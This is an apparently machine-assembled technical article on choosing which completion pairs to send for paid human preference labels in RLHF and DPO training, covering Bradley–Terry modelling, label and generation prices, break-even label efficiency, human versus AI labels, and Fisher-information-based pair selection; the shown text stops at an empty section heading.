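# Choosing which completion pairs people should label when labels are expensive and completions are cheap

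## The labelling decision and its basic terms

Developers first train a large language model to predict text from a very large corpus, then adjust it so that its answers suit the people who use it. Much of that adjustment relies on human comparisons, in which a person reads a prompt and two answers generated by a language model, then picks the better answer. Researchers call each answer a *completion*, the judgement a *preference label*, and the language model in training the *policy*. They call this family of training methods reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

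Developers have to pay a person to label each pair, but generating another completion takes only a little computing time. They can therefore generate far more completions than people will compare. Suppose a developer has a budget of 10,000 labels and uses one on each of 10,000 prompts. With two completions per prompt, each prompt has only one pair, so the developer has no choice to make. With a larger *completion pool* of N completions per prompt, the developer can choose from N(N − 1)/2 pairs, a number that grows quickly with N.

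| Completions per prompt (N) | Pairs per prompt | Pairs over 10,000 prompts | Share that 10,000 labels cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 10,000 | 100% |
| 16 | 120 | 1.2 million | 0.8% |
| 100 | 4,950 | 49.5 million | 0.02% |

The developer needs a *selection rule*, a procedure that picks the pair to label. The natural baseline for any such rule is *random pairs*, which the developer draws without considering the completions' content or a model's predictions of their quality.

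*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) treats the decision as a problem of experimental design. It represents the completions to a prompt as points and each possible comparison as a line between two points. A design $D$ assigns a probability to each line across all prompts. The developer draws $n$ lines from $D$, buys their labels and trains a policy $\hat{\pi}_n(D)$ on them. The best design maximises $\mathbb{E}[J(\hat{\pi}_n(D))]$, where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the random draws and labels, and $J$ is the average quality of the policy's completions minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Under this criterion, more accurate score estimates make a design better only if they improve the final policy.

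### What a preference label records

The simplest preference label, and still the standard one, is a binary choice between two completions. Labelling tools often allow other responses. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists options to call two completions equal or incomparable, scales for the strength of a preference, and full rankings of several completions.

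People do not make that choice consistently. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors to label data for OpenAI's InstructGPT models, after a screening test and with detailed instructions. Those labellers still agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. The usual way to describe such noise is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that every completion $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x, y)$, and that the chance of a labeller preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends on the two scores alone:

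$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "preferred to", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Scores of 2 and 1 differ by 1, so the labeller prefers the better completion with probability 0.73. A difference of 3 raises that probability to 0.95, and with a difference of 0 the labeller is equally likely to prefer either completion. The *quality gap* of a pair is this difference in scores, true or predicted.

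The contractors' 73% agreement rate gives a rough idea of the scale. If every pair had the same gap and the labellers chose independently, that rate would mean each labeller picked the better completion about 84% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of about 1.6. The gap varies between real pairs, so this figure is only a guide.

Bradley–Terry predicts the same labels from scores of 102 and 101 as from scores of 2 and 1, because it uses only the difference between them. Labels that compare completions to the same prompt therefore can't show that one prompt's completions are better than another's. The model also assumes that each completion has the same score for everybody, so when two labellers want different things from an answer, it treats their disagreement as noise.

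### How the labels train a model

The older of the two main methods begins with a *reward model*, usually a copy of the language model whose last layer the developer replaces so that it outputs one number, the score. The developer fits it by minimising

$$\text{loss}(\phi) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x_i, w_i) - r_\phi(x_i, l_i)\big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of labelled pairs, $x_i$ is the prompt of the $i$-th pair, $w_i$ is the completion the labeller preferred (the winner) and $l_i$ is the other completion (the loser). The reward model $r_\phi$ has adjustable parameters $\phi$. Dividing the sum by $n$ makes the loss an average over the labelled pairs. The quantity inside the logarithm is the Bradley–Terry probability of the label the person gave, so a low loss means that the reward model assigns high probability to the observed labels. If it scores the winner one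 point above the loser, that pair adds 0.31 to the sum. If it scores the winner one point below, the pair adds 1.31, and the fitting procedure pushes the two scores harder towards the labeller's order.

The developer then trains the policy against the reward model. The policy generates completions, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the policy towards high scores. A penalty keeps the policy close to the *reference policy*, the model training started from. The penalty is a coefficient $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, a measure of how much their probability distributions differ.

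Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from a known solution. For any scoring function $r$, the policy that best balances score against penalty is

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the reference policy generates $y$ in answer to $x$, and $Z(x)$ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the score gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible completion, which is hopeless in practice. But Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and in that difference $Z(x)$ cancels. Substituting what is left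 into the reward-model loss yields the DPO loss:

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x_i, w_i) - s_\theta(x_i, l_i)\big), \qquad s_\theta(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The policy in training is $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, and the other symbols keep their meaning. The implicit score $s_\theta(x, y)$ is positive when the policy has become more likely than the reference to generate that completion. If $\beta = 0.1$ and the policy now generates the winner twice as often as the reference and the loser half as often, the gap between their implicit scores is 0.1 × (log 2 − log ½), or about 0.14, and the policy gives the observed label a probability of 53%. Training continues to widen this gap, most strongly for pairs whose implicit scores are in the wrong order. The textbook *Foundations of Large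 Language Models* (2025) compares the procedure to ordinary supervised learning, since it needs no reinforcement-learning stage.

Both losses depend on a labelled pair only through the difference between its two completions' scores, so the choice of pairs determines which differences the model learns about. A reward model can then score completions that nobody labelled, whereas DPO directly raises and lowers the probabilities of the labelled completions. A selection rule for DPO therefore chooses the language model's training examples as well as the comparisons that people label.

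### From two samples to a chosen pair

Developers usually don't select which pairs to label. In the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues outline, the developer samples two completions from the reference policy for every prompt and sends that pair to a labeller. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) calls this passive exploration, because earlier labels don't affect which pair is sent next.

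Their alternative is a loop of generating, selecting, labelling and retraining. In each round, the researchers took 32 prompts and had Gemini Nano, a small Google model, generate 100 completions for each. A selection rule picked two completions per prompt, which meant choosing 32 pairs from 158,400 possible ones, and a simulated labeller gave each chosen pair one label. The researchers then refitted the reward model on the most recent labels, up to 3,200 of them, and the rule used the updated model in the next round.

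The pool can come from several models. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) generated completions with 30 openly available models from 12 families. This gave 435 possible pairs per prompt, of which they labelled one. They acknowledge that running so many models on every prompt takes substantial computation.

Many selection rules in such loops depend on *epistemic uncertainty*, the part of the uncertainty about scores that more labels would reduce. This excludes noise in the labeller's choice, since two equally good completions will split labellers evenly however many labels the developer buys. More labels would help when the reward model has not yet learned a large gap between two completions of an unfamiliar kind. Melikidze and colleagues estimate epistemic uncertainty by training several small scoring networks on the same labels, and they count a completion's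 score as uncertain when the networks' scores for it differ widely.

Retraining is optional. Han and colleagues choose the whole set of pairs before any labelling begins because, they argue, human labelling is costly to organise and easier in one prepared batch. In *Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, Jinnai and Honda (2024) also choose in advance, picking two of up to 128 completions by comparing their texts. A rule that relies on predicted scores needs either labels from earlier rounds or a reward model that someone else has trained. If a loop starts with no labels, the predictions in its first rounds are based on little data.

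### Prompts, pairs, and labels per prompt

Using a labelling budget involves choosing which prompts to label, which pair to label within each prompt, and how many labels to collect for each prompt. Studies often mix these three choices together.

Melikidze and colleagues isolate the choice of pair by taking exactly one training pair from every prompt under every rule, so no rule can gain by skipping prompts. Labelling costs still differ, because most rules need judgements of two completions per prompt, while one baseline needs judgements of the whole pool and another needs none. Han and colleagues optimise over all prompts and pairs at once, so a design can put much of the budget on some prompts and none on others. That may well be a better use of money, but it also means that an advantage over random pairs could come partly from avoiding uninformative prompts. Someone who must label every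 prompt could not count on all of that advantage. The same ambiguity arises in active learning, the branch of machine learning in which the learner picks the data to label. Kaufmann and colleagues describe its standard formulation as choosing from a list of candidate pairs. If each pair on the list belongs to a different prompt, choosing a pair also means choosing a prompt.

With a fixed number of labels, collecting more per prompt means covering fewer prompts. Ouyang and colleagues asked each labeller to rank between four and nine completions, which gives between six and 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt. If each comparison required one label, 10,000 labels would cover 10,000 prompts at one pair each, about 1,670 prompts at six, or about 280 at 36. Rankings are quicker to collect than the same number of separate comparisons, but the comparisons from one ranking are strongly correlated.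 When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them into the data as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they switched to processing all the comparisons from a prompt together.

Some rules that look like pair selection need labels in proportion to the size of the pool. The West-of-N strategy has a labeller score all N completions for a prompt and then trains on the best and the worst. It therefore uses N judgements to produce one pair, while a rule that selects the pair before labelling uses two. To compare the two fairly, Jinnai and Honda gave West-of-N only 2/N of the prompts, which is one prompt in 64 for a pool of 128. Counting only finished training pairs would miss this difference. *Label efficiency* is the number of times fewer labels a method needs than a stated baseline to reach the same result, and a figure for it means little unless it is clear what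 counts as one label.

### Who gives the labels

Evidence on whether selecting pairs is worthwhile comes from the prices of labels and computing, from statistical theory, and from experiments with a *simulated labeller*, a reward model or language model used in place of people. Researchers also use datasets that people have already labelled, hiding the labels and revealing only those for the pairs a rule selects. The rule can then choose only from pairs that people have already compared. In the remaining studies, people label the selected pairs during the study.

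Simulating human labels is common because, as Jinnai and Honda explain, real ones are expensive and hard to reproduce. Dwaracherla and colleagues scored completions with a reward model and then drew each label at random with the Bradley–Terry probability, so their simulated labeller sometimes prefers the lower-scoring completion. They built this labeller on Gemini Pro, which is much larger than the model underlying the reward model that guides selection, because people may behave in more complex ways than the learner can represent. Melikidze and colleagues had a large language model rate each completion from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, instruction following, honesty and helpfulness, and treated the completion with the higher average as preferred.

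It matters whether the labeller was a person or a model. A selection rule can do well by fitting the regularities of one particular model, such as a bias towards longer answers, and a simulated labeller spends no more effort on a hard pair than on an easy one. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) partly acknowledges these limits for its own simulated labels. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) reports that the two kinds of label also respond differently as the same budget grows. A saving measured with a model as the labeller therefore may not hold for people.

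## What a label costs and what a completion costs

With a selection rule, a developer generates extra completions to buy fewer labels. The rule is worth using only if the labels it saves cost more than the completions it adds. Published prices for one human preference label range from $0.10 to about $1.50, but most are researchers' estimates based on a price list or a project's total cost rather than amounts anyone paid.

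### The price of a human label

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) estimates its own labelling cost at $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. Fewer than 20 trained annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 judgements a week over about nine months, taking between 10 seconds and five minutes per pair. Some of the paper's authors labelled pairs without pay, so the same work might cost more at market rates.

Several later papers reuse an estimate of $0.67 per label from *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023). Lee's team took Google Cloud's list price for text classification, $90 to $129 per 1,000 units of 50 words, and applied the midpoint of about $0.11 per unit to the 304 words that a labeller reads on average in a Reddit post and two summaries of it. The estimate leaves out the cost of training labellers and any difference between experts and crowdworkers. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra,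 Kang and Ritter, 2025) cites the $0.67 as money that Lee's team spent, though the original is only a calculation. *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (2024) repeats that calculation, so the agreement between these papers doesn't confirm the price.

The highest figure is $1.30 per sample, from *Human or Synthetic?* by Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues. They divided a reported total of at least $60,000 by the 39,000 to 45,000 samples in an older dataset, which gave $1.30 to $1.55, and used the low end. The dataset comes from *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* by Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022). Crowdworkers held conversations with a language model, tried to provoke harmful answers, and chose the more harmful of two answers after each turn. Those on Amazon's Mechanical Turk earned $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations, or $1.50 to $1.90 per conversation. A four-turn conversation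 produced four comparisons, at $0.38 to $0.48 each, including pay for the worker's writing.

The cost of a label can also be estimated from the time it takes. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) reports that 21 evaluators took 56 to 57 seconds per categorical judgement, excluding idle pauses. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) measured 419 seconds for one choice between two long answers to deliberately difficult questions about a document. At $15 an hour, California's minimum wage in 2022, the two judgements would cost $0.24 and $1.75 in wages. Harder and longer material can make a label seven times as expensive at the same wage.

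Some developers also buy more than one judgement per pair because labellers often disagree. *HRLAIF* (2024) gives a price of ¥6.3 per pair with three annotators, or ¥2.1 per judgement. Simpler labels cost much less. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports $0.083 for deciding whether a TikTok comment is hate speech, but that price is a poor guide to preference labels because those require reading a prompt and two answers.

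None of these is a price for expert labour. If expert labour cost $100 an hour, the 419-second comparison would cost about $11.60.

### The price of a completion and of an AI label

Companies that run language models charge by the *token*, a piece of text about as long as a short word. They charge more for generated tokens than for prompt tokens. Banerjee and colleagues used July 2026 prices from Groq, one of these companies, for two small models. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) gives the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, an expensive model. The last column below shows the cost of a 300-token prompt and a 300-token completion at these prices.

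| Model | Price per million tokens (prompt / generated) | Source of the price | One completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | $0.05 / $0.08 | Banerjee and colleagues, July 2026 | $0.00004 |
| Qwen-3-32B | $0.29 / $0.59 | Banerjee and colleagues, July 2026 | $0.00026 |
| GPT-4o | $2.50 / $10 | *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, 2024 | $0.0038 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | $21 / $168 | *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, 2026 | $0.057 |

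The most expensive completion costs more than a thousand times as much as the cheapest. One human label costs $0.67, which would buy about 17,000 completions from Llama 3.1 8B or 12 from GPT-5.2 Pro.

The price of an AI label varies too. In 2023, Lee and colleagues calculated a price of $0.06 per label for GPT-4, which read each pair in both orders because models tend to favour an answer for its position. By February 2025, Raghavendra and colleagues paid $0.0011 per label for GPT-4o's judgements on school mathematics. Banerjee and colleagues had Qwen-3-32B judge each pair 32 times and took the majority verdict, which cost about $0.01 for a pair of helpful answers. Judging accounted for more than 98% of their spending on synthetic data, and generating the prompts and completions accounted for the rest.

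### The break-even rule

Let $c_L$ be the price of one label, $c_G$ the price of one completion, and $s$ the cost of running the selection rule on one completion pool. A random pair costs $c_L + 2c_G$. A pair selected from a pool of $N$ completions costs $c_L + N c_G + s$.

Suppose a developer needs $L$ labels on random pairs to reach some result. With a selection rule of label efficiency $e$, the developer needs only $L/e$ labels for the same result. Selection saves money when

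$$\frac{L}{e}\,(c_L + N c_G + s) < L\,(c_L + 2c_G), \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad e > \frac{c_L + N c_G + s}{c_L + 2c_G}$$

The fraction on the right is the break-even label efficiency. $L$ cancels, so the threshold is the same for small and large projects, as long as selection has no fixed costs. The three cases below assume $s = 0$.

| Case | $c_L$ | $c_G$ | $N$ | Random pair | Selected pair | Break-even efficiency |
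|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human label, completions from Qwen-3-32B | $0.67 | $0.00026 | 100 | $0.671 | $0.696 | 1.04 |
| Human label, long runs of GPT-5.2 Pro | $0.67 | $0.50 | 16 | $1.67 | $8.67 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4o label, completions from Qwen-3-32B | $0.0011 | $0.00026 | 100 | $0.0016 | $0.0271 | 17 |

In the first case, a pool of 100 adds less than three cents to the cost of a pair, so a rule covers that cost if it reduces the number of labels by 4%. The second case represents a long reasoning problem or an *agent* run, in which a model works through many steps before it answers. GPT-5.2 Pro's output costs $0.50 after only about 3,000 tokens. To cover the cost in this case, the rule must reduce the number of labels by more than four fifths.

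The third case has the same cheap completions as the first but much cheaper labels, so almost all the money goes to generating completions. As the label price falls towards zero, the threshold approaches $N/2$, which is 50 for a pool of 100.

Running the rule also costs money. *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* estimates that passing one sample through a model on rented processors costs $0.00013. If scoring a completion costs the same, scoring a pool of 100 adds about $0.013. This raises the threshold from 1.04 to 1.06 in the first case and from 17 to 25 in the third. A rule that needs a larger scoring model or repeated retraining would add more.

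The size of the project matters because there are fixed costs, such as the engineers' time to build the loop. Suppose these come to $5,000 and the rule has a label efficiency of 1.5 at the prices of the first case. The developer then saves about $0.21 for each label that random pairs would have needed, and recovers the $5,000 only if random pairs would have needed about 24,000 labels or more.

Rearranging the inequality gives the largest pool that a given efficiency can pay for:

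$$N < 2 + \frac{(e-1)(c_L + 2c_G) - s}{c_G}$$

A rule that is 1.3 times as label-efficient as random pairs would save enough on labels to cover a pool of up to 775 completions in the first case, but only three in the second. But a developer can't choose $N$ and $e$ separately, because a rule's efficiency usually depends on the size of its pool. A rule that does well with 100 completions may gain almost nothing with three.

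### When extra completions are too expensive

The second case assumes that a label still costs $0.67 when the completions are 3,000 tokens long. If a person had to read all of both completions, roughly 4,500 words in total, the label would cost about $9.90 at Google's list price, and the break-even efficiency would be 1.6 instead of 5.2. Long completions therefore make selection unattractive mainly when the labeller doesn't read most of what the model generates, as with an agent that takes hundreds of intermediate steps and returns a short answer.

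A developer can also label several pairs from the same pool. If people label four pairs from each pool of 16 in the second case, the generation cost per label falls to a quarter, and each label costs $2.67, or 1.6 times as much as a random pair on a new prompt. But the same number of labels would cover a quarter as many prompts, which could easily lower the label efficiency.

With AI labels, the threshold depends heavily on how the model judges. The 32 votes that Banerjee and colleagues bought for each pair cost far more than a completion from their 8-billion-parameter generator. At those prices, selecting from a pool of 100 would break even at an efficiency of about 1.4. With a single cheap judgement per pair, a rule that cut the number of labels fivefold would still lose money in the third case of the table. A developer with cheap AI labels would usually do better to label more pairs than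 to choose them carefully. When researchers use an AI labeller to stand in for people, the reduction in labels they measure may save money only at the price of human labels.

### Whether to buy human labels at all

The break-even rule compares selected human labels with random human labels. A developer could also spend the same money on AI labels, and Banerjee and colleagues measured what a developer gets from each kind. They trained Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, all base models, which are language models that have completed only the first stage of training. The tasks were giving helpful answers and summarising Reddit posts.

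For the synthetic data, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote both the prompts and the completions, and Qwen-3-32B labelled them. Each pair cost $0.0102 for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summarisation, against an assumed $1.30 for a human-labelled pair. For helpfulness, $100 therefore bought 76 human-labelled pairs or about 9,800 synthetic ones. The experiments used budgets of $100, $200, $300, $400 and $1,000 for both kinds of data, plus $13,000 for human data, enough for 10,000 pairs. Each model first learned to imitate the preferred completions and then was trained with DPO. Another language model, gpt-oss-20b, compared the trained models' answers with reference answers on 2,048 new prompts. A model's *win rate* is the share of these comparisons it wins.

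On helpfulness, synthetic data produced most of its improvement within the first few hundred dollars. Further spending added little, and at $1,000 Olmo's win rate fell from 0.876 to 0.794. The best human dataset, HelpSteer3, barely improved on the untrained models up to $1,000. At $13,000, HelpSteer3 beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo.

On summarisation, human-labelled data never matched synthetic data for any of the three models. Training on 230 human-labelled pairs lowered Qwen's win rate from 0.41 to 0.20. Qwen returned to its starting level only after about 6,000 pairs, costing $7,800, and reached 0.53 with 12,000 pairs, still well below its best result with synthetic data.

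The source of the human labels also mattered. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset infers preferences from the scores of Reddit comments, and training on it made all three models worse. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that Reddit scores reflect humour and visibility as well as helpfulness, and that forum comments don't read like an assistant's answers. Restricting the topics and filtering by score didn't solve the problem.

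They also tried dividing $13,000 between human and synthetic data, with 95% to 99% going to human labels. On average over two runs, hardly any of these mixtures beat the better of the two pure datasets. For summarisation with Llama, the mixtures had win rates of 0.52 to 0.56, compared with 0.59 for human data alone and 0.72 for synthetic data alone. Synthetic pairs are so much cheaper that, on helpfulness, spending 90% of the budget on human labels still buys about 14 synthetic pairs for every human one.

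Lee and colleagues had also found no gain from combining the two kinds of label. Human raters preferred summaries from a model trained on both kinds to the starting model's summaries 71% of the time, compared with 74% for a model trained on human labels alone. The difference was not statistically significant.

### How far the fixed-budget result reaches

Banerjee and colleagues assumed a single price per human label, although other teams had collected the datasets in quite different ways. Their conclusions held when they recalculated their curves for prices from $1.00 to $1.60, but most of the prices above fall outside that range. At $0.67, the 10,000 human labels would cost $6,700. At $0.10, the lowest price Liu and colleagues give, they would cost $1,000, the same as the largest synthetic budget. At that price, human data would match or beat synthetic data on helpfulness at equal cost for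 two of the three models. The summarisation result doesn't depend on the price in this way, because even 10,000 human labels did worse than the best synthetic data.

The other main weakness is that language models both labelled the synthetic data and judged the results. If Qwen-3-32B and gpt-oss-20b share a bias that people lack, the synthetic data gets an unfair advantage. As a check, two of the paper's authors judged 50 comparisons per task. The judge agreed with them 66% to 78% of the time, while they agreed with each other 80% of the time on helpfulness and 60% on summarisation. The judge therefore agreed with each person about as often as the two people agreed with each other, but with 50 comparisons, each rate is uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way.

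An earlier comparison with human raters makes the result more believable. Lee and colleagues trained one model on human labels and another on AI labels, without matching the cost, and asked people to compare the models' summaries. The raters preferred each model half the time. The reward model trained on human labels predicted human choices more accurately (79.3% against 74.2%), but this didn't lead to summaries that raters preferred.

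The fixed-budget experiment also compares whole datasets, and the synthetic pairs differ from the human ones in their prompts and completions as well as in who labelled them, so it can't isolate the value of a human judgement. All the trained models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the results might differ for larger models.

Based on these results, AI labels are the better choice for a developer with a few hundred dollars and an ordinary task. Choosing human-labelled pairs more cleverly would probably not change that. A selection rule would need a label efficiency of about 13 to get the effect of the $13,000 dataset for $1,000. Human labels make more sense when the budget is large or the developer has reason to distrust a model's judgement on the task.

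Another option is to have an AI label every pair and pay people to check only those it has probably labelled wrongly. *RLTHF* (2025) compares this with placing the human labels at random, using GPT-4o as the AI labeller. When people labelled 6% of the pairs, each targeted human label raised test accuracy 15.9 times as much as a randomly placed one on one dataset and 5.3 times as much on another. The ratios are so large partly because the randomly placed labels hardly raised accuracy. Still, they suggest that mixing may give poor results because the human labels are added without regard to where they are needed.

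### Getting several comparisons from one reading

Labellers spend much of their time reading, so getting more judgements from each reading is another way to reduce the cost of a comparison. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had people pick the best of four completions, which spread the effort of reading the prompt over more options. Each pick shows that the winner beats the other three, but not how those three rank against each other. The full rankings that Ouyang and colleagues collected for InstructGPT include that order.

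In the Reddit example, suppose that the post takes up 244 of the 304 words and each summary has 30. A labeller who ranks nine summaries reads 514 words, which would cost $1.13 at Google's list price, or about three cents for each of the 36 comparisons. Labelling the 36 pairs separately would cost about $24. The true saving is smaller, because ranking nine summaries takes more thought than choosing between two. The saving also shrinks when the prompt is short and the completions are long.

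The 36 comparisons are worth much less than 36 separate labels. If a labeller misreads one completion, up to eight comparisons can be wrong. Some comparisons are also redundant, because a labeller who ranks A above B and B above C has already ranked A above C. Nine completions have 362,880 possible orders, and it takes only about 18.5 yes-or-no answers to identify one of them. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the scores of nine completions have just eight independent differences, and the other 28 follow by addition and subtraction.

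Treating comparisons from the same ranking as independent overstates the amount of data. Splitting them between the training and test sets also makes the reward model look more accurate than it is. A fair measure of label efficiency would therefore count labelling time or money instead of comparisons.

CH-Wang and colleagues had annotators choose between two long answers and also mark the passages they liked or disliked, with reasons. This took 455 seconds instead of 419, or 9% longer. A language model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and each version formed a training pair with the one before it. One reading produced about ten pairs on average and needed negligible computing.

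CH-Wang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on these 1,303 rewritten pairs, and four people compared its answers with those of other versions. On the Elo scale, which turns the results of head-to-head comparisons into ratings, it scored 1634, against 1465 for a model trained on the 277 ordinary pairs. The 95% interval for that difference was wide, from 4 to 247 points. Most of the gain came from the kind of pair rather than the number, since the rating fell only to 1620 when they cut the rewritten pairs to 277.

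## What statistical theory says a comparison can teach

A selection rule can save labels only if some pairs improve the reward model more than others. Statisticians measure an observation's value by its *Fisher information*, which determines how precisely we can estimate an unknown quantity from it. For a preference label, Fisher information depends on how predictable the label is and how much the two completions differ.

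### The information in one label

The simplest case is a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of known features, $r(x,y) = \theta^\top \phi(x,y)$. The vector $\phi(x,y)$ lists numerical features of the completion, such as its length or number of factual errors, and $\theta$ contains the unknown weights behind people's choices. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the labeller prefers the first completion in a pair with probability $p = \sigma(\theta^\top d)$, where $d = \phi(x,y_1) - \phi(x,y_2)$ is the difference between the two completions' features.

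Let $h$ be 1 if the labeller prefers the first completion and 0 otherwise. The log-probability of the label is $h \log p + (1-h)\log(1-p)$, and its derivative with respect to $\theta$ is $(h-p)\,d$. This derivative is the push that the label gives to the estimated weights. Fisher information is the average of the push multiplied by its own transpose. Since the average of $(h-p)^2$ is $p(1-p)$, the result is

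$$I(d) = p(1-p)\, d\, d^\top$$

The outer product $d\,d^\top$ is the matrix whose entry in row $j$ and column $k$ is $d_j d_k$. Information from independent labels adds. With many labels, the covariance matrix of the errors in the estimated weights is close to the inverse of the total information.

The factor $p(1-p)$ is the variance of the label. It is 0.25 when the score gap is 0, 0.105 when the gap is 2, and 0.018 when the gap is 4. At a gap of 4, people choose the better completion 98% of the time, so the developer pays for an almost certain answer. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compares such a pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about how good either player is. If two pairs had the same feature difference, labeling one with a gap of 0 would be 14 times as informative as labeling one with a gap of 4.

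### Why some near ties are worthless

The feature difference usually varies from pair to pair. Two nearly identical completions have similar scores because their features are all similar, so $d$ is almost zero and the label provides almost no information.

The trade-off is easiest to see with a single feature. If its weight is 1, the feature difference $x$ equals the score gap, and the information is $x^2 p(1-p)$.

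| Score gap | Chance of preferring the better completion | $p(1-p)$ | $x^2 p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.197 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 0.42 |
| 2.4 | 0.92 | 0.076 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.09 |

The information peaks at a gap of about 2.4, where $x \tanh(x/2) = 2$. To estimate the weight with a standard error of 0.1, a developer would need about 230 labels on pairs with that gap, 510 on pairs with a gap of 1, and 40,000 on pairs with a gap of 0.1.

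With several features, completions can have equal scores and still be very different. Suppose people value accuracy and brevity equally. In one pair, the first completion is three points more accurate and the second is three points briefer, so $d = (3, -3)$ and the score gap is zero. In another pair, the completions differ by only a tenth of a point on each feature, so $d = (0.1, -0.1)$ and the gap is also zero. Labellers would split evenly on both pairs, but a label on the first pair gives 900 times as much information.

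That label shows how people trade accuracy against brevity, but not how strongly they care about the two together, because doubling both weights leaves the gap at zero. Information about the overall scale of the weights follows the single-feature curve and peaks at a gap of 2.4. A developer who bought labels only on ties would therefore never learn how large the gaps between completions are. Their size matters because training balances the score against the penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

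Choosing pairs only for their close scores therefore can't separate useful pairs from duplicates, while choosing them only for their different texts may select pairs with an obvious winner. The developer also has to estimate $p$ before buying the label, so with a poor early reward model they will misjudge which pairs are informative.

### Choosing a set of pairs

Two informative pairs may provide the same information twice. *D-optimal design*, a method that statisticians developed for planning experiments, takes this into account by choosing the set of pairs that maximises the determinant of the total information:

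$$\max \; \det\Big(\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\, d_i d_i^\top\Big)$$

The larger the determinant, the smaller the volume of the region in which the true weights plausibly lie. If the two features are accuracy and brevity, two labels on pairs that differ only in accuracy give a determinant of zero, because they leave the weight on brevity unknown. Labeling one pair that differs only in accuracy and another that differs only in brevity gives a positive determinant.

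If the developer already has total information $M$, adding a pair multiplies its determinant by $1 + p(1-p)\,d^\top M^{-1} d$. The term $d^\top M^{-1} d$ is the variance of the pair's estimated score gap, so it measures epistemic uncertainty. The best next pair has both an unpredictable label and a score gap that the developer can't yet estimate well.

Shen and colleagues apply this method to neural reward models, which learn their features during training. The last layer of such a model computes the score as a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, so they treat those outputs as $\phi$ and the last layer's weights as $\theta$. In each round, they use the current reward model to compute the features and predict $p$ for every candidate pair, choose a batch with a large determinant, obtain the labels and retrain the whole network. A variant adds the information from earlier labels to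 the total, which makes it less likely to choose pairs that repeat earlier measurements.

Checking every possible batch would take far too long. Shen and colleagues instead start with all the candidates, calculate how much the determinant would change if each pair had slightly less weight, and keep the pairs with the greatest effect. Scoring each pair separately is fast, but it may select several near-copies of one informative pair, which an exact search would avoid.

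The method can also choose comparisons across prompts, where a labeller judges which of two prompts received the better answer. A batch of 500 prompts with ten completions each has 22,500 pairs within prompts but about 12.5 million pairs in total. Features that depend only on the prompt cancel when both completions answer the same prompt, so only cross-prompt labels can reveal how those features affect the score. Learning this doesn't directly improve the policy, because adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change which completions the policy should favour. Any improvement has to come from the wider choice of feature differences. People may also find cross-prompt comparisons harder, such as deciding whether a recipe answers its prompt better than a legal summary answers its own.

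Last-layer selection depends on the quality of the features. A D-optimal rule can't select pairs to test a distinction that the network doesn't represent, and retraining changes the features used to choose earlier pairs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the field from a statistical perspective, notes that researchers have not fully studied how well such approximations work for deep reward models.

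### A guarantee for ordering every pair

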